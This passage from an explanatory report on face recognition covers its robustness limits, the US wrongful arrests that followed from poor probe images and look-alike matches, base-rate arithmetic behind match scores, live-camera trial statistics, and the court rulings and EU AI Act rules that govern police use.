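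Researchers have proved some results about such changes by measuring them in other ways. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies image classifiers against blur, shifts and gamma correction (a type of brightness adjustment), and measures each change by a setting such as the strength of the blur. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023) certifies face networks against changes in a person's attributes. It makes those changes with the internal controls of a face generator, so its guarantees cover only faces that the generator can produce, not photographs of real people.

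None of these certificates for embeddings covers a printed pattern on glasses, a real change of pose, or the entirely new faces that Kim and colleagues built from 100 similarity scores.

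## Police searches and wrongful arrests, 2019 to 2026

Certificates cover tiny changes to a photo, but the pictures police search with often differ from stored portraits by far more. Many come from shop security cameras and show a small, badly lit face turned to one side. To catch the resulting errors, police policies typically call a search result an investigative lead and require officers to confirm it before they arrest anybody. Police in the United States have still made at least 15 wrongful arrests after relying on an incorrect result, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in court on behalf of one of the people arrested.

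### A ranked list of look-alikes

In a police search, the nearest-anchor rule sorts the whole gallery by similarity to the probe, and the operator sees the top of the list. If the offender's photo is in the gallery and the probe is good, the offender will probably come first. If the offender isn't in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent, and the software has picked them from millions of people because they look like the offender. A larger gallery makes both a close look-alike and a false match more likely.

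FACES, a search system run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, had a gallery of more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photos. At least 196 agencies could search it. They run more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

### Blur as an unplanned perturbation

A poor probe can produce a wrong name even when the offender is in the gallery. In the first example, Anna's probe had a similarity of 0.62 with Anna's anchor and 0.31 with Boris's. If blur lowers the similarity with Anna's anchor to 0.30 and leaves the other unchanged, Boris ranks first. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would report no match, but a search that always returns a list would put Boris at the top.

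Blur, low resolution and shadow are unplanned perturbations that can be much larger than deliberate ones. Photographing a screen adds glare and colour errors. If these were as large as the 22.9 grey levels that Sharif and colleagues measured after printing and scanning, the change across a standard face crop would have a Euclidean length of at least 17, compared with the certified radius of 0.063 in the earlier example. Blur removes the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another, so its effect doesn't cancel out like random noise, although it isn't aimed at a particular anchor as a computed perturbation is.

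*OODFace* (December 2024) simulated 30 conditions, covering common kinds of image damage and changes in appearance, and found that they could seriously weaken the 19 face recognition models and three commercial services tested. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta and colleagues, 2024) is closer to police work, and NACDL (2026), an association of American criminal defence lawyers, cites it in a court brief. Bhatta and colleagues searched galleries of good portraits using blurred or low-resolution probe images. Both significantly raised the rate of false identifications, and the difference in that rate between men and women grew much more than the difference between Black and white people.

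The best current algorithms also do worse on poor images. NIST found this with kiosk photos, even though kiosk users deliberately stand in front of the camera. The Record reports that Clearview AI, whose search service many American police forces use, warns on its website that a poor probe image can reduce accuracy.

Most of the people in the known American wrongful-arrest cases are Black, although the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Biased software is one possible cause. Another is the makeup of the gallery, since the search can only return people who are in it. If police have photographed a larger share of Black residents than of white ones, a Black suspect's closest look-alike is more likely to be on file, even if the network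 is equally accurate for both groups.

### Robert Dillon and a score of 93%

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police went to a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, after a report that a man had tried to lure a child. A girl under 12 told them that the man had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The ACLU alleges that an officer then used a phone to take two photos of a computer screen showing the security footage. In the photos, the man's face is low in resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU also alleges that the officer in charge of the case sent pictures to nearby forces. It believes they were these photos, although police had access to the footage itself.

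A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the pictures through face recognition and, on 15 December, reported a 93% match with Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. It is unclear which system produced the score. The ACLU of Florida named FACES in its original complaint in June 2026, but in the amended version from July it mentions only a face recognition database and no longer sues the sheriff who runs FACES.

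The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything, said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident but knew the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure, but nobody showed the photos to the girl.

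Police also had evidence in Dillon's favour. Licence plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The officer left this out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

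Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, telling a local television station that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police had a similar written rule, but it did not tell officers how to check a result or require them to tell a judge about its limits.

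### Why 93% is not the chance that the match is right

A score of 93% measures similarity on the software's own scale. To work out the chance that the match is right, police would also need to know how often strangers score that high, how large the gallery is, and how likely the offender is to be in it.

Suppose that one pair of strangers in a million reaches the score and that the gallery holds 38.5 million people. There is a 50% chance that the offender is among them, in which case the offender certainly reaches the score. An average search then returns 0.5 correct candidates and 38.5 wrong ones at or above the score. Over many such searches, the share of these candidates who are the offender is:

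0.5 / (0.5 + 38.5) ≈ 1.3%

If only one pair of strangers in 100 million scored that high, the share would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.385) ≈ 56%. The screen could show 93% in both cases. If the offender isn't in the gallery, the match cannot be correct, whatever the score.

A face recognition match can be false even when the system gives it a score of 100%. A casino in Reno, Nevada, used face recognition to look for people it had banned, and in 2023 police arrested a truck driver, Jason Killinger, after a false match there. A former guard has sworn that staff received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some showing people who looked nothing alike, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while the guard estimated closer to 50%.

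### Why a line-up after a search proves little

Police normally use a photo line-up to test a suspicion that arose from other evidence, such as a fingerprint. An innocent suspect then has no special reason to look more like the offender than the other people shown. A face search removes this protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the offender. Police then choose the other photos to resemble the suspect, so those people usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. A witness who remembers the offender well may pick an innocent suspect because of this resemblance.

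The effect can be large. In the example above, suppose a candidate has a 56% chance of being the offender. A witness would pick the real offender 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 8 and raises the chance to 91%. But if the innocent suspect is a close look-alike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and raises the chance to 63%. (The percentages for the witness are invented.)

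In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (April 2026), Yu and Wessler of the ACLU counted at least seven people whom police had arrested after a photo line-up that included the face recognition match. A positive identification from such a line-up is much weaker evidence than it seems. The ACLU says the witness's choice merely repeats the search result, which is a slight overstatement, because a witness who rejects all six photos gives police a good reason to doubt the match. An officer's own comparison of the two faces is also much weaker evidence than it seems. The ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches.

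Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is far more useful. If the software returns 38 look-alikes from across Florida, most of them were probably nowhere near the crime, and phone, work or travel records can rule them out. In Dillon's case, the only such check the officer is known to have made was of the plate cameras, and the result was negative.

The Jacksonville sheriff's office relied on a line-up again in the case of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran security footage from the car park through face recognition software, which gave Richardson a score of 85%. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. Investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 33 days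 in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that it is wrong to assume face recognition was the deciding factor. But the only other investigative step Reason found on record was the line-up, which would not have included Richardson without the search.

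### Angela Lipps and a photo on a fake ID

The police search that led to Angela Lipps used a picture that may not have shown the thief. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police ran the photo from one fake ID through Clearview AI's software, which returned a social media photo of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Fargo's police chief later said detectives there had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the security footage.

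A person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photo. If the card carried a stolen picture of Lipps, the software matched it correctly, and a more accurate network would have returned the same name. If it showed someone else, the match was false. Either way, the result was weak evidence of who had walked into the bank. Lipps alleges in a lawsuit that West Fargo police had the same lead and declined to seek a warrant.

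US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota, where her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The jail released her on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. Some of that time had causes other than the face match. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of the detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations, and FindLaw notes that Lipps contested her extradition, which took time. She says she lost her home, her car and her belongings.

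Fargo police defended their safeguards in March 2026 and apologised a week later (Ratanpal, *Fargo-Moorhead News*, 2026). The department then issued temporary rules. Only criminal investigators may request a search, a commander must approve it and keep a record, and the search must go through a state or federal agency instead of another local force (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026).

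Lipps sued for $10 million in September. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city, in its answer, admitted it had no written policy on face recognition and no training of its own, but denied breaking the law. The city maintains that detectives used the match alongside other methods. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by 2 December the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case.

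### How many cases, and did any involve an attack?

Counts of wrongful arrests vary with the date and the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented American cases as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler listed 14 a month later, and Richardson's case brought the ACLU's total to 15. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

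These are minimum figures, because cases usually become known through a lawsuit or a reporter, and police don't always disclose that they used face recognition. The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose arrest in January 2025 led to an important ruling in Kentucky, is not among the 14 that Yu and Wessler list or the 15 in the ACLU's filing. There is also no reliable total of searches to compare the errors with. FACES alone handles roughly 100,000 searches a year, so known wrongful arrests are rare relative to searches, but nobody knows how many others there have been.

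No description of these cases mentions a deliberate perturbation. Poor images, look-alikes and weak investigations explain them well enough, although investigators had little reason to test for an attack. Some cases did involve ordinary deception that, like the fraud against face checks described earlier, didn't require computing a gradient. The thief in the Lipps case used a fake ID, and *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes another Jacksonville arrest that began with an innocent man's stolen Facebook photos.

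A successful dodging attack could put an innocent person in jail even if the attacker doesn't choose a victim. If a search always returns a list, an offender who pushes their own anchor out of it leaves only other people's names. To the police, the result would look the same as an ordinary failed search.

### Live cameras and the choice of denominator

Unlike a search with recorded footage, live face recognition compares each passer-by with a watchlist and alerts officers only if the score reaches a threshold, so it usually matches no one. Police in Western Australia tested it from marked vans between 22 June and 31 October 2026, with a watchlist of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

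Eight alerts were wrong in the first three months of the trial, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Police described this as about 0.0009% of the faces scanned, but it was also 3.8% of the alerts. The table compares the final figures, from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, with results from two British forces.

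| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Wales, 2017 | not given | 2,632 | 2,554 | – | 97.0% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

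For a passer-by who isn't on the list, the chance of a wrongful stop is close to the share of scans that produced a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, because nearly all the scanned faces produced no alert. About 1 alert in 32 was false over the whole Australian trial, so officers have good reason to ask for identification before handcuffing anyone.

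Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third measure, the share of the 122 people arrested whom courts do not convict. This would measure the value of the arrests more than the accuracy of the cameras, because a camera can correctly identify a wanted person whom a court later acquits.

Errors per comparison are a better measure of how strict the system was. Checking 1.38 million faces against 4,000 people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so nine errors amount to roughly one false match in 600 million. At a rate of one in a million, the trial would have produced about 5,500 false alerts. But the police figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, a number that rises as the threshold gets stricter.

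Commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the wrong alerts led to an arrest and that each ended with officers talking to the person. A live alert is easier to check than a match from crime footage because the officer only has to find out whether the person is the one on the list, and an identity document will usually settle that. Dillon's identity was not in dispute, and his driving licence could not have shown whether he was the person in the footage.

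The benefits are also clearer with live cameras. The Australian trial led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and welfare checks on 10 people. One woman had been wanted for 426 days. Police might have found some of these people without the cameras, but the trial had no comparison group to test this. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre questioned whether the results justified scanning more than a million faces, and said police had explained little about safeguards against misuse and bias.

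Police in South Wales spent more than £3.5 million on live face recognition over about seven years and made 93 arrests with it, or about £38,000 per arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. Wrong alerts fell from 2,554 in 2017 to none in 2022, although the number and kind of deployments also changed. The force now uses a threshold of 0.64. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's system and found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, false identifications rose and slight differences between groups appeared.

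Essex Police recorded only one wrong alert in 38 deployments, as Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports. Its watchlists held only 1,322 identities in total, which limits the number of possible false matches. Results from live cameras are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a search with no threshold would be across tens of millions of photos.

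### What courts and settlements now require

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case concerned a man who tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence in August 2024. Security cameras recorded his face clearly, so a poor image can't explain the error.

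Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives a full account of Osorio's wrongful arrest. A detective's face recognition search returned a mugshot of Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. Osorio's only resemblance to the suspect was that both were Black men with facial hair. The detective told the court that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and did not mention face recognition. Police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

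The detective asked for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith refused it for now, writing that unquestioning trust in face recognition differs little in principle from trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. He had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, so the detective, who denies wrongdoing, may still win immunity once both sides have produced evidence.

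The ruling might not have helped Dillon or Richardson, because in both cases police could also point to a witness. Detroit police also had a witness when they arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim of a carjacking had picked her from a line-up that followed a face search. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that an identification based only on such a search is inherently suggestive. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that in August 2025 a judge nevertheless dismissed her suit against the officer, finding that she had not shown a lack of probable cause.

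In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in a shoplifting case. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up that follows from it. Indiana law has a similar rule. Either rule would have required more evidence against Dillon and Richardson.

New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that defendants should usually receive basic information about the search that identified them, according to EPIC, a privacy group that took part in the case. A defence lawyer who has the candidate list and the probe image can see how many other people the software suggested and how poor the picture was. At least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of face recognition altogether.

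### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate rules for live cameras and recorded footage. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance except in emergencies. Much of the Australian trial, such as looking for people who had missed a court date, would not fit these exceptions.

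For recorded footage, the act forbids police from basing a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone. It also requires two trained people to verify a match separately, although national law can exempt the police. Both reviewers can still make the same mistake if the software gives them a close look-alike.

The act also requires high-risk systems, including those that identify people remotely, to resist attempts to alter their output. Suppliers must take appropriate measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The act sets no perturbation budget or pass mark, so a supplier could test against a weak attack and report a good result. Systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock, fall outside this high-risk category, although they are the natural target for impersonation.

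These high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for remote identification systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone the ban on most live identification by police.
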